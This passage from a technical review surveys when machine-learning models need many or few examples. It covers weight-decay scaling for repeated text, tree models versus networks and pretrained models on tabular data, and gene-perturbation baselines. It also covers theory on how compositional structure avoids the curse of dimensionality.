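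Tuning every model separately is too expensive for large training runs. Baron and colleagues therefore searched for the best settings in 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs, and fitted a rule:

best weight decay ∝ U^(−0.87) × N^0.40 × (epochs)^0.66

Doubling the number of epochs calls for about 1.6 times the weight decay, and doubling the model size calls for about 1.3 times. In one test, this rule was refitted using only runs that took at most a sixteenth of the target run's compute. The settings it predicted were close to the best and clearly better than leaving the settings unchanged.

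They also added a term to the penalty law for the gain from an ensemble. With 100 million tokens and constant settings, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations and then rose. Adjusting the settings and using ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same amount of computing and below 3.20 with ten times as much. Adjusting the settings alone only delayed the rise. Their ensembles average probabilities rather than log-probabilities, so the gain does not exactly equal the variance across seeds.

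### Tests at larger scale

Moderate repetition has the strongest support at scale, from the 8.7-billion-parameter model and its 44 billion tokens. The evidence on heavy overfitting comes from much less text. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million tokens. Baron and colleagues tested their full recipe on 100 million, though with 12 times as much computing as the runs they based it on. Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice on models with up to 5 billion parameters, but with at most 500 million tokens. Kim and colleagues repeated their study with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage at each size, which their fitted curves predict will persist.

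Models trained on the largest text collections are far from these conditions. The 1.4-billion-parameter model of Kim and colleagues had seven parameters per token of text, a ratio that would require 105 trillion parameters for 15 trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on that much text has nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that a second pass would give a loss about 0.00001 bits per byte higher than fresh text would. This extrapolates the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, but it suggests that such a model could be trained on the same text several times with little harm.

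The experiments use close to the amount of text available in some smaller languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian amounts to about 100 million tokens. Text can also be scarce in specialised subjects. Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained for four epochs, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens gave 39.2 per cent. Stronger weight decay did not help here, so the best remedy for overfitting in a model trained from scratch may not suit a pretrained one.

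## Deep networks against trees and linear models on small datasets

Most tables of data are much smaller than the text that trains even a small language model. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 76 per cent of the datasets on openml.org, a site for sharing such tables, have fewer than 10,000 rows. Each row is an example, such as a patient, and each column is an input, such as age or blood pressure. If flexibility leads to high variance, networks should do worst on small tables and lose there to more constrained methods. Networks did lose on tables for about 20 years, but mostly to methods based on decision trees, which are also flexible.

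### Boosted trees and unlike columns

A decision tree sorts rows into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms. For each row, it predicts the average output of the training rows in the same group. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees. It starts from the overall average, fits a tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats this hundreds of times. Suppose the average house costs 300,000 and one house sold for 400,000. If the first tree puts that house in a group with an average error of 80,000, and the fraction is a tenth, the prediction for that house rises to 308,000. The next tree is then fitted to the errors that remain, which for this house is 92,000. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known gradient boosting programs.

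Boosting can fit almost any training set exactly, given enough sufficiently deep trees. Flexibility alone therefore cannot explain why a network performs worse than boosted trees, and the two methods also differ in which functions they favour.

Convolutional networks exploit symmetries in photographs that a table of ages, postcodes and blood pressures lacks. Moving every value one column to the right would make the table meaningless. Almost the only symmetry that tables share is that the order of their rows and columns doesn't matter. Trees also have practical advantages, according to *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), because they handle mixtures of numbers and categories directly and tolerate noise and missing values.

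### Three tests from 2022

*Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared three tree methods with four kinds of network on 45 datasets. The study cut larger training sets to 10,000 rows and tried about 400 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset. The tree methods outperformed the networks at every tuning budget, even though the study had removed missing values and columns with many categories. Most of the trees' lead remained on datasets with only numerical columns.

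The team then altered the tables to find out why.

- **Irregular targets.** Smoothing the outputs of the training rows made trees much less accurate but hardly affected networks. The networks had apparently not been learning the abrupt changes in the first place, as their spectral bias would suggest.
- **Irrelevant columns.** Boosted trees lost little accuracy when up to half of the columns were missing, so many columns carried little information. Removing the least useful ones narrowed the gap between simple networks and trees, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.
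- **Rotation.** A rotation replaces the columns with mixtures of them, such as the sum and difference of height and weight, without losing information. After random rotations, networks did better than trees.

A simple network's first layer forms weighted sums of the columns, and its random starting weights favour no direction, so the network learns about equally well from the original columns and from mixtures of them. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it needs only one test for "age above 50" in the original table, but many tests to approximate the same boundary when age is spread over several columns. The original columns usually mean something by themselves, so splitting on them one at a time suits the data.

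Lacking this preference increases error when examples are few. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that, in the worst case, the number of examples a rotation-invariant method needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. Ordinary linear regression is such a method, and its error due to noise is σ²p/(n − p − 1), as given earlier. With 100 examples and ten useful columns, this error is 0.11σ². Adding forty irrelevant columns raises it to 1.02σ², and all of the increase is variance, because the weights on those columns are zero on average.

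Across the three tests, failing to fit the abrupt changes is bias, while irrelevant columns mainly add variance. This is an inference, because Grinsztajn and colleagues measured only accuracy.

### What tuning and ensembling change

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) selects 51 of 1,053 datasets that represent real prediction tasks, with 500 to 250,000 training rows. It tests 16 methods, most of them with the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings. The "ensembled" version of a method combines models with different settings in a weighted average.

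CatBoost ranked first when each method used only its single best combination of settings. With ensembling, networks were the strongest individual methods on average.

TabArena rates methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a dataset. A random forest with default settings, which averages many separately grown trees, is rated 1,000. The table gives ratings from a later version of the leaderboard, which *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs team, 2026) splits by dataset size. RealMLP is a fully connected network trained from scratch on each dataset.

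| Method and settings | 500–10,000 rows (36 datasets) | 10,000–100,000 rows (15 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, default | 1,212 | 1,264 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 1,382 | 1,522 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,455 | 1,608 |
| CatBoost, default | 1,305 | 1,572 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1,337 | 1,586 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,349 | 1,600 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,158 | 1,260 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,338 | 1,490 |
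| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,372 | 1,572 |

With default settings, the network loses to CatBoost at both table sizes. With tuning and ensembling, it leads CatBoost by 106 points on the smaller tables, which means it does better about 65% of the time, and nearly ties on the larger ones. If networks lost because they had too few examples, one would expect the opposite pattern.

Ensembling raised RealMLP's rating by 73 points on the smaller tables, LightGBM's by 34 and CatBoost's by 12. This suggests that the tuned network still had more variance to average out than the tree models. Some of the gain may come from lower bias, though, because the weights in the average come from held-out data. The improvement also takes a lot of computing, as tuning RealMLP typically took about 49 minutes per 1,000 training rows, against 22 minutes for CatBoost.

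### A prior learned from artificial tables

TabPFN, the network that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature*, needs no training on the user's table. They trained it once, for two weeks on eight graphics cards, on about 100 million artificial tables. Each table came from a random recipe:

1. Draw the number of rows and columns and other general properties.
2. Draw a random network of causes and effects, in which each quantity depends on others through a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree.
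3. Feed random numbers through it, adding noise along the way, to produce the rows.
4. Choose some of the quantities as columns and one as the output, and hide the output in some rows.

TabPFN is a transformer that learned to predict a table's hidden outputs from the rest of the table. Given the labelled rows of a real table together with new rows, it predicts the outputs for the new rows in a single pass, without changing its weights. Its layers alternate between combining information within rows and within columns, so the order of rows and columns does not affect the predictions.

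Suppose the recipe produces mechanism m with probability P(m). For a labelled table D and a new row x, the predicted probabilities with the lowest average cross-entropy are

P(y | x, D) = sum over all m of P(y | x, m) × P(m | D)

where P(m | D) is proportional to P(m) × P(D | m). This is Bayes' rule, with the recipe as the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. Training on enough artificial tables brings the network close to this answer without anyone having to compute the sum.

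A good prior can replace many examples. Suppose the output copies column A in half of the artificial tables and column B in the other half, with a 10 per cent chance of error in each row. A real table has three rows in which A and B differ, and the output matches A in all three. The probability of this is 0.9³ if A is the right column and 0.1³ if B is, so three rows are enough to favour A by 729 to 1. TabPFN applies the same principle with a prior that covers far more possibilities.

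Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN beat tuned boosted trees on average across 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it scored 0.952 and tuned CatBoost scored 0.822, on a scale where the best method on each dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This scale can make small differences look large. They also found that TabPFN fitted step functions well, whereas ordinary networks tend to smooth them.

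Only the user's table can be small. The largest model in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) processed about 131 billion artificial rows in the first phase of pretraining alone, though nobody had to collect them. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat held that designers must build the important properties in, and here they do so through the procedure that generates the artificial tables. That procedure contains general knowledge about tables but nothing about the user's specific task.

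### Who leads at which size in 2026

On the TabArena scale used above, TabPFN-3.5 with default settings scored 1,796 on the smaller tables, 341 points ahead of the tuned and ensembled RealMLP, and 2,293 on the larger ones, 685 points ahead. The advantage of pretrained models is therefore no longer limited to small data.

Several other pretrained models have held the lead in 2026. *LimiX-2* (2026) reported an overall rating of 1,963 in September, and Kumo Tabular took first place in November. Like TabPFN-3.5, Kumo Tabular converts each number into sine and cosine values at several frequencies, which makes small differences between numbers easier to detect.

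Ensembling and better inputs still help these models. In *TabFM*, Kong, Ilan and colleagues (2026) raised their pretrained network's classification rating from 1,769 to 1,838 without changing its weights, by adding combined columns and averaging predictions over 32 versions of each table. The rating reached 1,941 when a language model wrote new columns for each dataset.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) presents BeyondArena, a broader benchmark of 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows. As of early 2026, pretrained models did best on tables with up to 10,000 rows and remained competitive up to 100,000. Methods trained on the table itself did better on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from groups absent from the training set, such as a new hospital. Size and grouping were the only dataset properties with a significant effect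 after the team controlled for the others.

By September, TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and ensembled fully connected networks still outperformed both it and tree models on large and grouped tables. Kumo Tabular took first place in November. For the benchmark's 44 regression datasets, *TabAbax* (2026) lists Kumo Tabular at 1,498 points and TabPFN-3.5 at 1,383, on a scale that sets default XGBoost at 1,000.

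Dataset size has a similar influence on results with medical data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on the small diabetes and heart-disease datasets, but the differences were within the variation between repetitions. XGBoost scored clearly higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reported a draw between the two kinds of model.

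### Gene perturbation

Deep networks have done worse at predicting the effects of genetic perturbations, where there are many variables and few independent examples. In a perturbation experiment, researchers switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Two of the screens in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* included over 170,000 cells each but only 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations. Cells with the same perturbation are repeated measurements of one example, so a model that predicts the effects of new perturbations has only hundreds or low thousands of training examples.

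Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Five were foundation models, pretrained on large collections of single-cell measurements. The main dataset contained the activity of 19,264 genes after each perturbation of 100 single genes and 124 gene pairs. The team trained the models on all the single-gene perturbations and half of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits.

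The simplest serious competitor adds up the effects of the two single perturbations:

prediction for A and B together = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

The additive rule, which sums the effects of the two single-gene changes, has no adjustable weights and uses no data on pairs. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this rule. It predicts well because genes rarely interact in a way the experiment can detect. About 4 per cent of the combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene (5,035 of 124,000) showed an interaction. None of the deep models found these interactions better than a rule that always predicts normal activity, and so flags an interaction wherever the two single effects add up to a large change.

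Two baselines were used for predicting the effects of perturbing single genes missing from the training set. One was the average response to all training perturbations, and the other was a linear model that describes each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers. Across three datasets, none of the deep models tested on this task consistently beat either baseline.

High variance does not seem to be the main reason. For most genes, the predictions of three foundation models hardly changed between perturbations, and those of two other deep models changed much less than the real responses. A method that gives nearly the same answer for every input has a large bias, although the team did not measure bias and variance separately.

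The foundation models' pretraining data seem to have been unsuitable. Gene descriptions from two of these models gave the linear model no consistent advantage over descriptions computed from the training set. Descriptions of perturbations learned from a different type of cell helped, and the linear model that used them consistently beat everything else. Pretraining helped here only when the earlier data included the effects of interventions.

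The measure of success can also hide useful predictions. If 50 of 1,000 genes change by one unit, predicting no change gives a total squared error of 50. A model that identifies all 50 but predicts only half of each change, and is off by 0.25 on the other 950 genes, has a larger total error, about 72. But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they looked only at the genes that changed most, and when they used a correlation instead of a distance, so the choice of measure cannot be the whole explanation.

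Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that its calibration matched or beat deep models on four datasets in a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

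*Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three deep models on ten datasets. It also proposed a way to score how well predictions capture effects beyond systematic variation, which is the differences from unperturbed cells that perturbed cells share. If most perturbations cause the same stress response, for example, a method can score well on the usual metrics by predicting that response every time, without distinguishing the effects of one gene from those of another.

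Later work has not clearly reversed this result. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, reports that several newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better, but describes the question as unsettled. It recommends choosing the measure to fit the intended use. For instance, a laboratory deciding which genes to test next may care more about finding the strongest effects than about a small average error over all genes.

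## Why high-dimensional inputs need not require exponentially many examples

The gene experiments measure thousands of values per cell, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of numbers. According to statistical theory, the number of examples needed to learn a function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Several kinds of structure prevent this growth, and the one that best explains the use of many layers is that the function is built up from small parts.

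### The curse of dimensionality in numbers

When n examples evenly cover a d-dimensional region, the distance between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d). Halving that distance therefore takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for 10 inputs and about 10³⁰¹ times as many for 1,000 inputs.

Smoothness helps, because the value of a smooth function at one point reveals more about its values nearby. If a function has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial can follow it across a cell of width h with an error of about hˢ. Consider an estimator that divides the region into such cells and fits a polynomial in each. Its squared bias is about h²ˢ. A cell holds about nhᵈ examples, so the variance is about 1/(nhᵈ). Narrower cells lower the bias and raise the variance, and the two balance when h is n^(−1/(2s+d)). The squared error is then about

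n^(−2s/(2s+d))

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can improve on this rate for general functions with s derivatives. *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Langer, 2020) starts from this result. The table shows what Stone's result implies for functions with two derivatives.

| Inputs d | Exponent | Data to halve the squared error |
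|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 0.29 | 11 times |
| 50 | 0.074 | 12,000 times |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 2²⁵¹ times, or about 4 × 10⁷⁵ |

Stone's result applies to every estimator, so deep networks cannot converge faster than Stone's rate on general functions, but they can match it apart from logarithmic factors. For a network with W weights, the variance is roughly W/n and the squared bias roughly W^(−2s/d), and choosing W to balance them gives Stone's rate. An influential earlier analysis had reached only n^(−s/(s+d)) for ordinary fully connected networks. At that rate, halving the squared error for a function with ten inputs and two derivatives would take 64 times as much data, instead of 11 times. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, closed this gap by constructing a narrower network that approximates equally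 well. A narrower network helps because the number of weights in a fully connected layer grows with the square of the width.

The enormous data requirement comes from the class of functions being learned, and the tasks that networks learn must have some structure that general functions lack.

### Fewer dimensions than inputs

The number of inputs, called the ambient dimension, can be much larger than the number of ways the data vary. Suppose someone photographs a cup on a turntable and changes only the cup's angle and the camera's distance. Each picture may have a million pixels, but two numbers determine all of them, so the pictures lie on a two-dimensional surface in a million-dimensional space. The dimension of this surface is the effective dimension of the data (a different quantity from the effective dimension of a model with weight decay). Kohler and colleagues cite studies of human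 movement in which data on an arm had 21 dimensions overall but only four to six in any one neighbourhood.

Theorists proved in 2019 that the rate for deep networks can depend on the dimension of the surface instead of the ambient dimension. For photographs, though, even the surface has many dimensions. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet. If the function has two derivatives, halving the error in 50 dimensions takes about 12,000 times as much data. The function would need around 11 derivatives to reach an exponent of 0.3, about the value that Hestness and colleagues measured for wrong first guesses on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because Stone's rate is for squared error, but there is no obvious reason for an object's class to depend so smoothly on the pixels. Kernel methods can also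 exploit a low-dimensional surface, so this structure does not explain why deep networks outperform them on images.

Another possibility is that the data vary in many directions but only a few matter for the task. For example, the output might depend on 1,000 inputs only through two weighted sums, which statisticians call a multi-index model. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training on such a task, in which the network first searches for the relevant directions and then fits the function of those variables. But one hidden layer is enough for this, as Cagnetta and colleagues point out, so multi-index models give no reason to use more. They also describe object recognition poorly, because the pixels that show a cat change whenever the cat moves.

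The relevant inputs can also differ from case to case. Kohler and colleagues studied hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using 12 inputs for each hour. They conjectured that the weather is unimportant during rush hour on working days in spring and autumn, but important on days off. They proved that for such functions, the error of sparsely connected networks can fall, as examples are added, at a rate determined by the number of inputs that matter in each region of the input space. On the rental data, these networks predicted better than the other nonparametric methods they were compared with.

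For images, a natural assumption is locality. In its simplest form, the output is a sum of contributions from small patches. If each patch has nine pixels, d in Stone's formula becomes nine, and halving the error takes about 9.5 times as much data, however large the image is. Favero showed that very wide convolutional networks can adapt to the patch size in this way. But a sum over patches cannot represent a relation between distant parts of an image, such as whether two earrings match.

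### Functions built from small parts

Composition allows such relations. Consider a function of eight inputs with the form

f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

The output depends on all eight inputs, and distant ones can interact, but each of the seven pieces has only two inputs. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compared the network sizes needed to approximate functions of n variables to within ε. If all that is known is that the function has s derivatives, a network with one hidden layer needs about

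ε^(−n/s) units

and no reasonable method of approximation does better. If the function is a tree of two-variable pieces with s derivatives each, a deep network with the same tree structure needs only about

(n − 1) × ε^(−2/s) units

The deep network has a small subnetwork for each of the n − 1 pieces, and each handles a two-dimensional problem. With two derivatives, an error of 0.1 and constants ignored, the eight-input function takes 70 units instead of 10,000. With 1,024 inputs, it takes about 10,000 units instead of about 10⁵¹².

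Errors in the lower pieces pass through the upper ones, but the total error can still be kept small. Suppose each of three levels adds an error of at most ε. If no level magnifies the errors in its inputs, the total error is at most 3ε. If each level at most doubles them, the total is at most ε + 2ε + 4ε = 7ε.

The comparison is slightly unfair to shallow networks, because their bound is for smooth functions in general, and functions built as trees of small pieces are a special case. Poggio and colleagues thought it natural to assume that shallow networks have no general way to exploit the tree. There are proofs that depth helps with some particular functions. For example, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions that a network with two hidden layers can represent at moderate size, but that require exponentially many units with one hidden layer.

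The deep network's connections must include the tree but need not match it exactly. The advantage comes from the small number of inputs to each piece, which removes n from the exponent. It does not depend on weight sharing, which amounts to assuming that all the pieces at one level are the same function.

The statistical rates improve in the same way. If a piece with K inputs has s derivatives, its contribution to the squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+K)), where n is the number of examples, and the error of the whole function falls at the rate of its slowest piece. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved this in 2020 for networks with sparse connections, and Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer extended it to fully connected ones. With two-variable pieces and two derivatives, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data, whether the function has ten inputs or 1,000. The number of pieces still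 affects how large the error is to begin with. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) combines this with low effective dimension by allowing each piece either to have few inputs or to receive inputs that lie on a low-dimensional set.

These rates are for networks with fewer weights than training examples, but many networks in use have more weights than examples. In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by limiting the size of the weights rather than their number. The network can then be arbitrarily wide, but the rate is much slower. For a tree with 1,024 inputs and two derivatives per piece, their formula gives an exponent of 1/42, so halving the error bound takes 2⁴² times as much data, or about 4 trillion times. For a general function of 1,024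 inputs, the factor is 2²⁵⁷. The data requirement for trees does not grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the bound is far too weak to explain what large networks achieve. Huang and colleagues do not know whether the rate can be improved.

All of these guarantees also assume that training has found the best-fitting network of the permitted kind.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

To study what training does find, Cagnetta and colleagues invented a family of artificial classification tasks with a known hierarchy. Each class has m equivalent forms, each a short sequence of high-level features. Each high-level feature in turn has m equivalent forms made of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. In a picture, for example, a class might consist of a face, a body and a background, and the face might consist of eyes, a nose and a mouth. The rules are random but fixed for each task,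 and no sequence can stand for two different features. The network receives only the lowest-level features and the class.

In an example with eight classes and three levels, each level has eight possible features. The class expands into a pair of features at the first level, and each feature expands into another pair at the next level, so an input consists of 2³ = 8 features. Each of the seven pairs (1 + 2 + 4) can take eight equivalent forms. With eight classes, that gives 8 × 8⁷, or about 16.8 million possible inputs.

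In the experiments, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about

c × mᴸ examples

for c classes, where success meant bringing the test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. In this case, that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. The next table applies the formula to other depths.

| Levels | Features in an input | Possible inputs | Examples needed by a deep network |
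|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

The number of examples needed grows as the cube of the input length, so doubling the length requires eight times as many. Fully connected networks with enough layers gave similar results, although nothing in their connections reflected the tree. This is relevant to the 1992 forecast that designers would have to build in the important structure.

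Cagnetta and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on inputs of four features, varying the number of possible values for each feature. The networks learned only when trained on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs, and the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, but these tests kept the length fixed, so the claim that the examples needed also grow exponentially with length is an extrapolation.

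Even deep networks whose connections matched the hierarchy needed exponentially many examples under lazy training. In lazy training, as described earlier, a very wide network's weights barely change, so its hidden layers keep nearly the same features they had at the random start. In feature learning, those features change substantially. The scale of the starting weights and of the output layer largely determines which of the two happens.

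### How the networks find the hierarchy

The networks solve the task by learning which pairs of low-level features are equivalent, meaning that they stand for the same higher-level feature. Swapping one pair for an equivalent one never changes the class, so within each class, the two pairs occur equally often. Pairs that stand for different features usually occur at different rates. Once a network treats equivalent pairs alike, an input of eight features is in effect a sequence of four, and repeating the step reduces it to two and then one.

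The number of examples needed depends on how easily these differences in frequency can be detected. In the example with three levels, there are 64 possible pairs at the lowest level. For a given class and position, a chain of three choices among eight forms determines the pair, which gives 8³ = 512 chains, or an average of eight per pair. Because the rules are random, the number of chains per pair varies around eight by about √8, or 35 per cent. This variation is the signal that distinguishes one pair from another. A training set of P examples contains each combination of class and pair about P/512 times, with relative random fluctuations of about 1/√(P/512). These fluctuations shrink to the same 35 per cent when P/512 is 8, so P is 4,096, which matches the formula.

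Cagnetta and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing pairs in the input with equivalent ones and measuring how much the hidden layers' activations changed. With too few training examples, the activations changed about as much as they did for a different input. This sensitivity disappeared at about the training-set size at which the test error fell. Replacements at the lowest level no longer affected activations from the second layer onwards, and replacements one level higher no longer affected them from the third.

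They also built versions of the task that kept the hierarchy but made every pair equally common in every class. On these, the accuracy of deep convolutional networks stayed close to chance even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Parity is the special case of this task with two classes, two forms and two values per feature.

The original task satisfies none of the other assumptions that could have made it easy. In the example above, every sequence of eight features is possible, so the data do not lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The class depends on all the features, and changing a single feature can change the class, so the function is neither smooth nor dependent on only a few directions. Composition and visible traces of the hidden features were enough to make the task learnable without exponentially many examples.

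Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved the positive half of this finding in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*. They showed that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks from about mᴸ examples, apart from smaller factors. They train the network one layer at a time, starting from the input, and each layer learns to predict the class from a single patch. Equivalent patches have the same class probabilities, so the layer gives them nearly the same output, which the next layer can treat as one symbol. The proof assumes that the network's patches match the known size of the groups and that the rules leave a strong enough signal at every level. It does not cover ordinary training of all layers at once.

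The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and informal arguments. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) credits Yatin Dandi and colleagues with showing in 2025 that deep networks can learn another class of hierarchical functions from far fewer examples than any shallow model needs. Ren and colleagues describe that guarantee as partial and conditional for targets that require more layers.

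### Functions that are compositional but hard to learn

Danhofer and colleagues argue that composition from small parts explains the success of deep learning in general. They call a function compositionally sparse if it can be built from pieces that each take at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and the number of pieces grows no faster than some power of the function's number of inputs. They proved that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this property. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives a version of the proof for numbers of limited precision. Each step of a program changes its memory based on a few symbols, so the whole run can be written as a circuit of simple gates with at most three inputs each. Replacing each gate with a tiny network produces a deep network whose size also grows no faster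 than some power of the number of inputs.

The theorem cannot explain on its own why networks learn to recognize objects but not to predict the outputs of encryption, because it applies to both tasks. Encryption functions are efficient to compute, so they are compositionally sparse, but they are designed so that nobody can predict their outputs from examples. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proved that if secure functions of this kind exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of moderate size. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this result.

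Polynomially many examples can be enough in principle to learn any efficiently computable function, however many inputs it has. For example, a circuit of 10,000 two-input gates takes about 300,000 bits to describe. By the bound for short descriptions that Wilson uses, any circuit of that size that fits about ten million examples would, with high probability, be wrong on fewer than 10 per cent of new ones. The number of inputs hardly affects this calculation. The obstacle in practice is computing time, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the circuit.

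Gradient descent can also fail to learn functions that a network could easily represent. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) lists many experiments in which this happened with compositions of functions. It also notes that most theorems about such failures concern the worst function in a class, which may not resemble the functions people care about.

Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, identify sensitivity to noise as a more general problem for hierarchies. One example is a function that takes the majority vote of three bits, then the majority of three such votes, and so on for ten levels, using 59,049 bits. If the bits are independent and each flips with a probability of 5 per cent, the final result stays the same in only about 58 per cent of cases. A function that changes this easily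 has almost no correlation with any simple function of its inputs, so gradient descent has little initial signal to follow.

Li and Mossel proved that this happens in any hierarchy of two-valued functions on separate, independent inputs if each piece is far enough from linear. The difficulty for gradient descent on fully connected networks grows exponentially with the number of levels. The number of levels usually grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs, so for most pieces the resulting lower bound is only a power of the input's length. It becomes exponential in the length if the pieces have no correlation with any single input, as in parity. In the Random Hierarchy Model, c × mᴸ also grows exponentially with the number of levels, and removing the correlations likewise makes the task unlearnable.

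The number of examples needed seems to depend on whether a learner can detect parts of a function before it knows the whole. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) states that depth helps when each intermediate step exposes a simple signal that stands out from the noise in the sample. Staircase functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with inputs of +1 or −1, are a standard example. A network can learn x₁ first and then add one variable at a time. The product x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone is a parity and offers no such steps, because it has no correlation with the product of any smaller set of these variables.

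Labels for intermediate steps can also supply the traces. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) proved that networks trained one layer at a time can learn very deep hierarchies if each example also has labels for the simpler concepts. A photograph of a car, for example, would also have labels for its wheels, windows and curves, though the learner would not need to know which labels are simpler. Some of these functions are probably intractable to learn from the final label alone. Daniely suggests that the internet provides labels at many levels of difficulty, but concedes that a training example usually has only one of the labels that apply to it. Danhofer and colleagues suggest something similar about text, which often contains the intermediate steps of an argument or calculation.

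### Evidence from natural data

There are physical reasons to expect natural tasks to be compositional. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions the proposal that natural data come from processes in which each scale interacts mainly with the next. For instance, edges form parts, and parts form objects.

Favero tested one consequence with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If someone adds a small amount of noise to a photograph and the model removes it, only details change. A hierarchical model of the data predicts that as the noise increases, low-level details change gradually, but the chance of recovering the original class drops suddenly at some noise level. Experiments on images agreed with this, and a related prediction about which parts change together held for both images and text. These results support some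 kind of hierarchy in natural data, but they do not show that it has the form that makes learning easy.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 equivalent forms, it gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is roughly what modern networks need. This is weak evidence, because they assumed reasonable values for the numbers of levels and forms rather than measuring them. With four levels, the formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000 examples.

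No one has yet measured the pieces of a natural task such as recognising animals, or how many inputs each piece has. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (October 2026) cites work that still treats the learnability of compositional functions as an open question.

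## What has been achieved with very high-dimensional inputs

Researchers have trained networks on many natural tasks without knowing how much structure those tasks have. The results show whether the training sets people could collect were large enough. The table describes five well-documented systems.

| Task and system | Numbers in one input | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet, 2012) | 150,528 | 1.3 million photographs |
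| Predicting protein structure (AlphaFold 2, 2021) | about 200,000 | about 100,000 known structures |
| Forecasting global weather (GraphCast, 2022) | 471 million | 57,000 weather states |
| Solving differential equations (deep BSDE, 2017) | 100 | unlimited simulated examples |
| Controlling a robot from camera images (RT-1, 2022) | 1.6 million | 130,000 demonstrations |

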